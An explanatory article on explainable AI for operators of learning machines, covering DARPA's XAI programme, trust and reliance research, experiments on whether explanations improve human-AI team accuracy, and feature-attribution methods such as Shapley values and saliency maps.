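# Explaining New Kinds of Machine Learning to the People Who Work With Them

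## Why people working with learning machines ask for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to tell people why a computer system produced an output or took an action. Some of this work is for engineers who debug a model or regulators who have to approve it. Some is for operators, who work with the machine during a task and must decide whether to act on its output. Operators include pilots, intelligence analysts, clinicians and people who direct robots. Many of the machines they work with now use learned behaviour, whereas older ones followed instructions a programmer wrote.

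In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of a project at the US Defense Department's research agency, Gunning and Aha describe an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. Suppose that halfway along, the vehicle leaves the paved road for a farm track. The operator can't tell from the map whether the vehicle's sensors have detected a blocked bridge or its software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. If the bridge is blocked, the operator should leave the vehicle alone, but if the software is wrong, the track may end in a bog.

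*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a briefing on the same project, lists six questions that a user would want to ask such a machine: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how to correct an error. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. An operator who learns about the blocked bridge understands why the vehicle made this turn, but still doesn't know how it would handle a flooded ford, which is what matters for the next mission.

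Aviation researchers are now testing such teams. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) paired air traffic controllers with a digital controller that does some tasks itself and settles the division of work with the human as they go. The pairs handled up to 25% more traffic in simulation than the sector's current maximum, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI* reports that 24 test-pilot students flew a Learjet 25 with and without an assistant that searches manuals and emergency procedures in seconds. The pilot still has to judge whether the procedure the assistant finds fits the fault.

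### What the operator has to know

An operator and a vehicle of this sort form a human-machine team, meaning one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to finish a shared task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by an expert committee for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses nearly the same definition. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, also requires that the partners coordinate and negotiate as they work.

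The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" raises expectations no designer can meet. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make it clear that the machine serves the person's goals. The committee replied that members of a team must depend on each other but need not be equals. A search dog belongs to a rescue team even though nobody expects it to search as a human would, but a map is not a teammate of the soldiers who rely on it. The committee doubted that a human-machine team would outperform either partner alone unless the people in it could understand and predict the machine, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its input, and control it in time. The choice of term makes little difference to the subject of explanation, because a user of supertools would need to be able to do the same things.

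Two terms from psychology describe what the person has to keep in mind. A mental model is someone's working idea of how the machine behaves and where it fails, built up over weeks of training and use. Situation awareness concerns the present moment, and the psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening (the vehicle has turned left and slowed down), understanding it (the vehicle is going round a blocked bridge), and projecting what will happen next (the vehicle will rejoin the road beyond the river in about ten minutes). *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) sorts explanations by the same levels, according to whether they describe the current state of the world, explain the agent's current decision, or let the user predict its later behaviour.

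The standard measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which researchers freeze a simulated task at a random moment, blank the display and quiz the person on the facts. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, cite an experiment by Endsley in which people who monitored a fully automated system had lower level 2 awareness (comprehension) than people who worked with partial automation or none. Green and colleagues also warn against inferring awareness from results, since good awareness makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and an operator can be lucky.

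From here on, "explanation" means information about why a system produced an output or took an action, such as a message that a vehicle's planner rejected a bridge because of a sensor reading. This differs from display transparency, which is a live view of what the system is doing, plans to do and predicts will happen, such as a line on the map showing the vehicle's planned path.

### A program that could print its reasons

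Early expert systems could easily explain their conclusions. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, identified the bacteria causing an infection and recommended drugs, using rules its builders had collected from physicians. One rule, paraphrased, is that if an organism is gram-negative and a coccus, there is strong evidence, weighted 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program turned such rules into answers. Every rule combined a few elements from a set of 60, and each element had an English template with blanks, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. As it ran, the program also stored a tree of its goals. For each goal, it recorded the question it had asked or the rules it had tried, and why any rule had failed.

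A physician using MYCIN could type WHY whenever the program asked for a fact. In the worked example, the question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. WHY displays the goal that the answer will serve (finding the category of the organism), three facts already established, and the rule that still needs a fourth. A second WHY moves up a level, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW works in the other direction. When the physician asks how the program established that the gram stain was negative, the reply is that the physician supplied this fact in answer to question 11.

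This explanation was faithful, meaning that it matched what actually produced the output, because the rule on the screen was the rule the program had run. But it didn't show a student why the rule was a good one. William Clancey found how much MYCIN's rules left out when he tried to reuse them to teach medical students. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug deposits in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. MYCIN also couldn't justify the order in which it considered hypotheses. It tried the rules for a goal in numeric order, and the numbers reflected only when someone had entered each rule.

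### Systems with no rules to print

With machine learning, the operator doesn't even have a list of rules to read. A neural network, the most common kind of learned system, holds a very large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs score well on examples or in practice runs. One could print every multiplication that led the vehicle onto the farm track, but even a complete and accurate printout would be useless, because its lines may not correspond to anything the operator would recognise, such as a bridge. Researchers call such a model a black box, and a model whose decision rule a person can read a white box. The National Academies committee compared the difficulty to explaining how to ride a bicycle.

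The vehicle's planner could be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program, usually called an agent, tries actions in a real or simulated environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training shapes the agent's policy, the learned rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Training aims to maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designers might give points for arrival and deduct some for delay and damage, without specifying anything about farm tracks. If the policy takes a farm track, the reward that training associated with the turn may come twenty minutes later, so an account of what the cameras registered at the junction will leave out much of the reason.

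Large language models pose a different problem. These neural networks learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. A language model can work as an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a search engine or a robot's controls, and run in a loop where each result feeds the next step. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes large general-purpose models entering teams in transport, medicine and defence. When an operator asks a language model for its reasons, it nearly always gives some, and they are well written. Many models also write a reasoning trace, the text they produce while working towards an answer. The fluency of either text is not evidence that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and the operator has no direct way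 to compare the text with the model's computation.

Some systems change after delivery, either because developers retrain them on new data from the field or because they keep learning in use. They can learn by either of the two methods above. These changes can make the operator's mental model outdated. Someone who has learned over forty missions that the vehicle avoids soft ground may be wrong on the forty-first, with nothing on the display to show it. The committee expected this to strain operators considerably. It noted that even conventional software can change by remote update with little notice, and called for research on ways to convey such changes quickly.

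### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017 and planned to run it for four years. It adopted an ambitious definition, under which an explainable system should be able to give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Of these, MYCIN could only give its rationale.

Eleven teams built systems. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Gunning and Aha describe three technical strategies. A team could alter a neural network so that it learned features a person could name, use a method that produces a readable model from the start, or probe a finished black box and fit a simpler model to its behaviour. All three strategies rested on a belief that the most accurate methods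 tend to be the hardest to explain. The well-known chart of that trade-off is labelled notional and plots no measurements.

Every team also had to supply an explanation interface, the part that presents the explanation to a user. Kong and colleagues likewise distinguish between a model that researchers can explain and an interface that serves a particular user on a particular task. They treat pilots and operators of advanced military systems as a separate group because they want deeper technical information than ordinary end users do.

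The programme set two kinds of problem. In one, software sifts large amounts of video and other data and makes recommendations to an analyst, who decides which to report. In the other, an operator directs autonomous systems through a series of missions. The systems learn their policies in simulation and explain their behaviour in an after-action review, and the operator then decides which tasks to delegate next time. This explanation comes too late to help during the mission, whereas the analyst gets one before deciding what to report.

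DARPA insisted on experiments with people, arguing that no automatic score could establish whether an explanation had helped anyone. The experiments compared users who received explanations with three other groups: users of the same system without explanations, users who received only partial explanations, and users of a standard system with no explanation feature. Researchers measured user satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental model, task performance, and appropriate trust, also called calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the machine's reliability in each case. Teams could also choose to test whether users could correct the system's errors.

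By July 2021 the studies had involved about 12,700 participants. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation Turek gave on DARPA's behalf, reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make their performance worse. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Users trusted the system much more when they could also give it advice than when they only received explanations.

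The preference is the least informative of these results, because people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. The finding about wrong outputs matters most to an operator, because that is when an operator needs help. Some caution about the numbers is warranted, because around 10,800 of the participants worked through the studies unsupervised on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and someone doing a short online task is a poor stand-in for a trained pilot. According to the presentation, the takeaways also come from an evaluation report from May 2019, halfway through the programme.

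Measures of an explanation's success can differ widely, as one project with practising radiologists shows. The radiologists saw a chest image along with examples, chosen by an algorithm, of what a classifier had learned about collapsed lungs. They could predict the classifier's output better than they could predict the condition itself. This suggests that they had a good mental model of the classifier, but it isn't evidence that their diagnoses improved.

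Developers had particular trouble with reinforcement learning. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's look back at its part in the programme, reports that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and not suited to explanation at all. Explanations also had to fit the scenario closely to be useful, so a single explanation tool is unlikely to work for every machine.

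### The National Academies report and the question of timing

The 2022 committee addressed a difference in timing between DARPA's two problems that DARPA had not discussed. It divided what an operator needs into display transparency, which supports situation awareness in real time, and explainability, which gives the logic or factors behind an action afterward. The committee expected people in fast, dynamic operations to base their decisions mainly on the live display. They cannot take in a long explanation under high workload. They can study it in a debriefing, which improves the mental model they use to read the display next time. When people have time to review a recommendation before acting on it, as the analyst often does, both the display and the explanation can directly inform the decision.

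The committee noted that this was an expert judgement. Experiments had shown that live transparency can improve performance, but the information on the displays varied so much between studies that the committee could not say which items were worth including. Specialists also disagreed about whether to use live displays. Some thought that learning machines make them more necessary, because the operator's mental model will so often be out of date. Others thought that people doing a demanding military task would have no attention to spare for them, and wanted the information given in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards.

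## How an explanation changes whether an operator accepts the machine's advice

After reading an explanation, an operator still has to decide whether to accept the machine's output. Suppose the vehicle on the farm track sends a message that the bridge ahead is impassable. A good message makes the operator more likely to let the vehicle carry on if the bridge really is impassable, and more likely to order it back to the road if it isn't. Many of the explanations researchers have tried make people more willing to accept the advice whether or not it is correct.

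### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the act of using the machine. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so an overloaded operator may hand a task to a machine they distrust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do.

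Operators over-rely on a machine when they accept wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject correct output. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

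An operator's trust can be right on average but wrong in a particular case. Lee and See distinguish the overall level of trust from its resolution, which is how finely it tracks differences in what the machine can do. An operator who is 80% confident in every message from the vehicle, when 80% of the messages are right, has the right level of trust but no resolution, and can't tell the blocked bridge from the shadow. An explanation of a single decision is supposed to help the operator tell such cases apart.

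### Trust without information

Lee and See propose that trust forms by three routes, which the National Academies committee applied to explanations. A person using the analytic route works out how the machine reached its conclusion and judges whether the reasoning holds. A person using the analogic route matches the machine to a familiar pattern. A machine that talks like a pilot can gain the trust people give to pilots, whatever its explanation contains, and a page of unfamiliar mathematics can reduce that trust. The affective route depends on emotion. People tend to trust what makes them feel safe and rewarded, so an explanation's tone and apparent confidence matter.

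Only the analytic route depends on the operator learning how the machine reached its decision. It is slow, and the committee warned that it may be too demanding when a typical user cannot follow the machine's reasoning.

The vehicle's message might read "Route hazard confirmed, diverting to protect the schedule." This sounds like a competent driver and is reassuring, but it contains no evidence about the bridge. Lee and See cite research in which wording alone made a difference. Dominant users took more readily to software that told them "You should definitely do this", and submissive users to software that told them "Perhaps you should do this". The committee also pointed to studies in which explanations raised trust without adding meaningful new information, at the risk of over-reliance.

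### What acceptance does to the team's accuracy

More acceptance can make a team more accurate or less, and some arithmetic shows when. Let p be the probability that the machine is right. The operator accepts its advice with probability a when the advice is right and with probability b when it is wrong. After rejecting advice, the operator works out an answer alone and gets it right with probability h. The team can then reach a right answer in three ways. The operator accepts right advice, or rejects right advice but arrives at the right answer anyway, or rejects wrong advice and finds the right answer. Adding these up gives

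Team accuracy = p(a + (1 − a)h) + (1 − p)(1 − b)h

In this example, the machine is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), and the operator is right 60% of the time after rejecting its advice (h = 0.6). Without an explanation, the operator accepts 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The team is then right with probability 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.816. The table compares this with two explanations, one that mainly persuades the operator and one that exposes the machine's errors.

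| | Accepts right advice (a) | Accepts wrong advice (b) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.816 |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.806 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.852 |

The persuasive explanation makes the team slightly less accurate, although the operator now accepts nearly all the good advice. Each extra percentage point of good advice accepted (a) adds p(1 − h), or 0.32 of a point, to the team's accuracy, and each extra point of bad advice accepted (b) subtracts (1 − p)h, or 0.12 of a point. The persuasive explanation raises a by 8 points and b by 30, which adds about 2.6 points of accuracy and subtracts 3.6. An operator who accepted everything would score 0.80, the same as the machine alone, and one who could always tell right advice from wrong would score 0.92.

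If an explanation raises a and b by the same amount, the team's accuracy changes by p − h times that amount. An explanation that only persuades therefore raises the team's accuracy when the machine is more accurate than the operator and lowers it when the operator is more accurate.

The formula greatly simplifies by assuming that h is the same whether the operator has rejected right or wrong advice. This can't be true when there are only two possible answers, because an operator who rejects the machine's answer must give the other one, which is right only if the machine was wrong. In that case the three scores become 0.800, 0.804 and 0.860, so the persuasive explanation does no harm, though the one that exposes errors is still much the best. In tasks with many possible answers, the cases the machine gets wrong may also be the hardest for the operator, which would lower h in those cases and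 make exposing errors less valuable.

Accepting more of the machine's advice helps when the machine is far better than the person. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the machine was far better in earlier experiments where researchers had credited explanations with improving decisions. In one of these, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help and explanations, but the AI scored 87.0% by itself. In every experiment that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, the AI would have done better without the person. Explanations could have raised scores in such experiments just by making people defer to the AI more often, so the higher scores are poor evidence of understanding.

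### Answers that are cheaper to check

A better test is whether the team is more accurate than either partner alone, which researchers call complementary performance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a team reach it only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Someone who sees only this claim must trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick. A failed check can leave the question open, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route reaches the exit.

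Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a person check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that both use highlighted text. In the first, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that states this in a trusted source. Reading that sentence is enough to verify the answer. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects near the beginning. The review does contain that praise, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, which a reader can discover only by reading the rest.

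They see two ways an explanation can fail to help. The machine may be wrong for a credible reason, as with the film review, so the explanation gives no warning. It may also be right for a bad reason, which could lead a careful operator to reject the correct answer. Even an operator who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no work. In the vehicle example, a camera image of a gap in the bridge deck would let the operator check the claim in seconds. A statement that the forward camera contributed most to the decision would not, even if it were accurate.

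Fok and Weld argue that, for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether someone can use it to check the answer. A complete list of a large model's weights would be faithful but useless for checking an answer, while a justification made up afterwards might be easy to check. They accept that faithful explanations may help people build a better picture of the machine's abilities over time, which is the purpose of an after-action review. The argument therefore applies better to an analyst with a recommendation on the screen than to an operator deciding what to delegate next week.

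For some problems, the operator can do little to check the machine's advice. Nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend in two years, because the outcome depends partly on events that neither the operator nor the machine can observe.

Fok and Weld support their case with a table of 29 earlier tests. They judged that the explanation did not enable verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those, the team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three it did, but it did just as well when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In the remaining five tests, people could verify the answer, and the team outperformed both partners every time. These tests used trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations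 counted as verifiable after the results were public, and five successes are not many. The table is therefore better evidence that ordinary explanations rarely help than that verification explains the successes.

Experiments that vary the effort of checking give more direct evidence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five of them, with 731 people in all, for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their theory is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a right answer. Someone who accepts wrong advice may be making a reasonable choice, given how much work a check would take.

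Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right in 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and this path ran through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The path reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made little difference in small and medium ones (10 by 10 and 25 by 25). Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, and suggest that these weren't hard enough for the path to save much effort.

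The other studies varied the explanation and the reward:

- When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong answers more often than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- When each right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, over-reliance fell.
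- In a study of what explanations were worth to people in money, participants valued them more when they were easier to follow and when the maze was harder.

The result for written directions is the most useful to a designer. The directions described the same path as the highlighting, so only the effort of using the information differed. But the mazes favored the theory, because every error by the simulated AI was visible, and a path through a maze is closer to a worked solution than to an account of why a program chose it. The experiments establish that easy checking can reduce over-reliance, but not how often the explanation methods in real use make checking easy.

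### Two tests with less obliging explanations

Bansal and colleagues tested more common kinds of explanation on 1,626 people. They chose three tasks in which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate, so that neither could do well just by deferring to the other. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Every group that worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence in that answer. Some groups also saw the words that most influenced the AI's judgement of a review or, on the law questions, a human expert's short argument for the answer.

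People working with the AI did better than either did alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. For beer reviews, people alone scored 0.82 and the AI alone scored 0.84. People scored 0.89 when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 0.88 when they also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is the effect a persuasive explanation has in the formula.

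Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, people saw the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made them less inclined to follow low-confidence advice but did not significantly improve their final answers, perhaps because doubting the AI helps only people who can then solve the problem themselves. In the second, an expert chose the highlights in the reviews. People rated this version more helpful but were no more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

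This fits the verification argument quite well. Checking a highlighted phrase in a beer review requires reading the review, which is the whole task. The law questions fit too, since the expert could write a plausible argument for a wrong option. But Bansal and colleagues did not vary how checkable the explanations were, so their experiment can't show that this caused the result. Fok and Weld were both on that team, so their theory is partly an interpretation of their own earlier results.

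For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The highlights were the same kind as for beer, so the format can't explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already get these reviews right without help, and that they learned to discount the AI after catching some obvious mistakes. If so, whether an explanation helps someone spot an error depends on what they already know. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory, in which a person can verify an answer only if they know the task well enough to recognise a right one. Trained operators might therefore catch errors that an online volunteer would miss.

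A more recent experiment examined what happens in people's minds between reading an explanation and accepting bad advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw the AI's recommendation with a feature attribution, a score for how much each input, such as the car's make, contributed to the recommendation. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers tampered with its input data until it was right only half the time.

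They counted how often people switched from a wrong first judgement to right advice, and from a right one to wrong advice. The harmful switches were more common, at about 1.0 per person against 0.6. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome.

People who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and both opinions were associated with more harmful changes of mind. In the statistical model, these two paths contributed +0.211 and +0.217. The direct path from perceived transparency was negative (−0.255), as one would expect if understanding the AI helped people resist bad advice. The three paths add up to +0.173, so on balance perceived transparency was associated with more harmful changes, and to a similar degree with more helpful ones (+0.174). In a task with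 two possible answers and a machine that is right half the time, accepting more right and more wrong advice in equal measure does not improve accuracy.

The result on responsibility usefully adds to Lee and See's three routes. A person might accept bad advice without thinking the machine especially competent, because they no longer feel responsible for the outcome. But the evidence for the whole chain is weaker than it looks from the coefficients. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they only measured trust and responsibility, in a survey after the task. People who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify having done so. Perceived transparency and trust were also closely correlated, at 0.774, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The simplest comparison avoids these problems, but the correlation between seeing an explanation and harmful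 changes of mind was only 0.105, too small to tell apart from zero with 200 people. The experiment gives a plausible account of how explanations could mislead people, but it doesn't establish that the explanations it tested did.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Many experiments measure reliance by how often people agree with the machine. In the formula, this rate is pa + (1 − p)b. For the three rows of the earlier table, it is 0.84 with no explanation, 0.964 with the persuasive one and 0.78 with the one that exposes errors. Ranking the three by agreement would reverse their correct order.

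Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure whether people rely on a machine appropriately. From 729 search results they kept 22 studies that tried to measure this, and left out those that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of answer. Even among the 22, eight reported how often people agreed with the machine and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, though neither rate takes account of whether the machine was right. Twenty of the studies also collected subjective ratings, such as trust or confidence, which can be high just because the system tends to agree with the person.

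Ten of the studies counted over-reliance and under-reliance separately, which is an improvement, but this method still counts existing agreement as reliance. If the operator already believes that the bridge is blocked and the vehicle reports that it is blocked, the operator's acceptance counts as appropriate reliance even though the advice changed nothing. Another ten studies avoided this problem by recording the person's answer before and after the advice, then calculating two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. The last two studies assessed whether the technology's influence on the person had been beneficial or detrimental.

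*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In the experiment, 288 people decided on eight loan applications, with various explanations or none. Feature explanations did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the AI to decide otherwise, improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. Counterfactual explanations also increased reliance when the AI was right. But the study measured reliance as agreement with the AI, and participants saw the advice before giving any answer of their own, so we can't tell whether an explanation changed someone's mind or they would have made the same decision anyway.

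Fok and Weld have a different objection, which applies to any measure that judges acceptance by how the case turned out. Two loan applications could have identical details and receive identical advice, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under such a measure, accepting the advice would be appropriate in the first case and over-reliance in the second, though nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when a person accepts advice from a machine they should expect to outperform them. By that standard, an operator who is right 60% of the time does nothing wrong in following a machine that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the machine fails.

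Perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good results either. In another of their examples, two people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both people recognise every right answer, so they accept and reject the same advice, and their reliance is equally good. But one is right 80% of the time without help and the other 50%, so their final scores are 82% and 55%. Fok and Weld conclude that team performance is the better measure.

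Cau and Spano point out that researchers also have people record a first answer to make them think harder before they see the advice, so an experiment that includes this step may not reflect how people behave without it. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used some version of the step, and 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers. An operator supervising a moving vehicle will seldom have time to record a first answer before reading the vehicle's message.

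## Scoring the inputs behind a decision

The input scores that Matschak and colleagues showed to people valuing cars are an example of feature attribution. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, counts it among the most common types of explanation in decision support. When the input is an image, software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the pixels, also called a saliency map. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's project page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, includes highlighted features in medical images among its case studies. The laboratory also warns that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

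### Sharing out a threat score

Suppose a program uses the speed and heading of each radar contact to give it a threat score from 0 to 1. A fast aircraft flying towards a ship scores 0.8. To explain that score, attribution software compares it with a baseline, such as the program's average score when it has neither input. The software then gives the program every combination of the two inputs and records each score.

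| Inputs supplied | Threat score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Speed alone | 0.3 |
| Heading alone | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The two inputs together raise the score by 0.7, and the software has to divide this between them. The amount each input adds depends on which comes first. If speed comes first, it adds 0.2 and heading then adds 0.5. If heading comes first, it adds 0.1 and speed then adds 0.6. Averaging over both orders gives speed 0.4 and heading 0.3.

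These averages are Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's output given only those inputs. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half.

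Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) present the case for this formula in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. The scores add up to the whole change in output. Inputs that always make the same difference get the same score, and an input that never makes a difference gets zero. Blending two models blends their scores in the same proportions. Shapley proved that no other rule has all these properties. Under this formula, in a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each and another holds 2, each party gets a third of the credit for passing a law, because any two of them make a majority.

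In the threat example, the scores of 0.4 for speed and 0.3 for heading don't show that most of the increase in the output comes from the two inputs together. Speed alone raises the output by 0.2 and heading alone by 0.1. The other 0.4 appears only when the aircraft is both fast and inbound, and the Shapley formula splits it evenly between the two inputs. A different program might output 0.1 for neither, 0.5 for speed alone, 0.4 for heading alone and 0.8 for both. The effects of its inputs just add up, yet its Shapley values are the same.

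The difference matters if the ship's alarm sounds when the score is above 0.4. Suppose the aircraft turns away, and this has the same effect as withholding its heading. The original program's score drops to 0.3 and the alarm stops, while the other program's score drops to 0.5 and the alarm continues. An operator who sees only the attribution can't tell whether the alarm will stop.

### Hiding an input from a model

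Few models can run with an input missing, so the scoring software has to fill the gap. It can average over values that are plausible given the other inputs, but then an input the model never uses can still get credit. If a model uses only speed, but fast aircraft tend to fly high, altitude will get a score because it carries information about speed. The software can instead draw replacement values without regard to the other inputs. Unused inputs then score zero, but some test cases will be impossible, such as a helicopter flying at the speed of a jet. Neither method is wrong, but they produce different scores, so users have to know which one the software uses.

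The number of combinations of inputs doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs. SHAP, a widely used package based on Shapley values, therefore estimates the scores from a sample of combinations. LIME, another common tool, creates many variations of the case being explained, fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's outputs, and uses the weights as the scores.

For neural networks there is a quicker method, which produces most heat maps. The software calculates the gradient, meaning how fast the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This can miss important pixels when the network is already so confident that small changes make no difference. Integrated Gradients deals with the problem by moving gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one and adding up the gradients on the way. With x for the real input, b for the baseline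 and f for the model, the score of input j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

where α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). Like Shapley values, these scores add up to the total change in output.

### Heat maps of a scrambled network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The randomised network could no longer recognise a bird, so a heat map explaining how it recognised one should have changed.

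Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed. It works like a plain gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, failed too. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer, did change. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's outline was still visible after much of the network had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

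The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a filter that involves no trained model, produces very similar pictures. A clinician could therefore mistake a neatly outlined lung for evidence of the classifier's reasoning, when the outline came from the X-ray itself.

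A method that fails the test isn't always a bad one, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps of the trained network looked different from its maps of a random one. When an image has only one object, a map of any network may highlight it. Developers should therefore run the test on the kind of images their operators will see.

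### Disagreement between methods

Even methods that respond to the model can give different answers about the same case. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 said they often saw these disagreements. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method scored a past bankruptcy as counting towards refusal and another scored it as counting against refusal.

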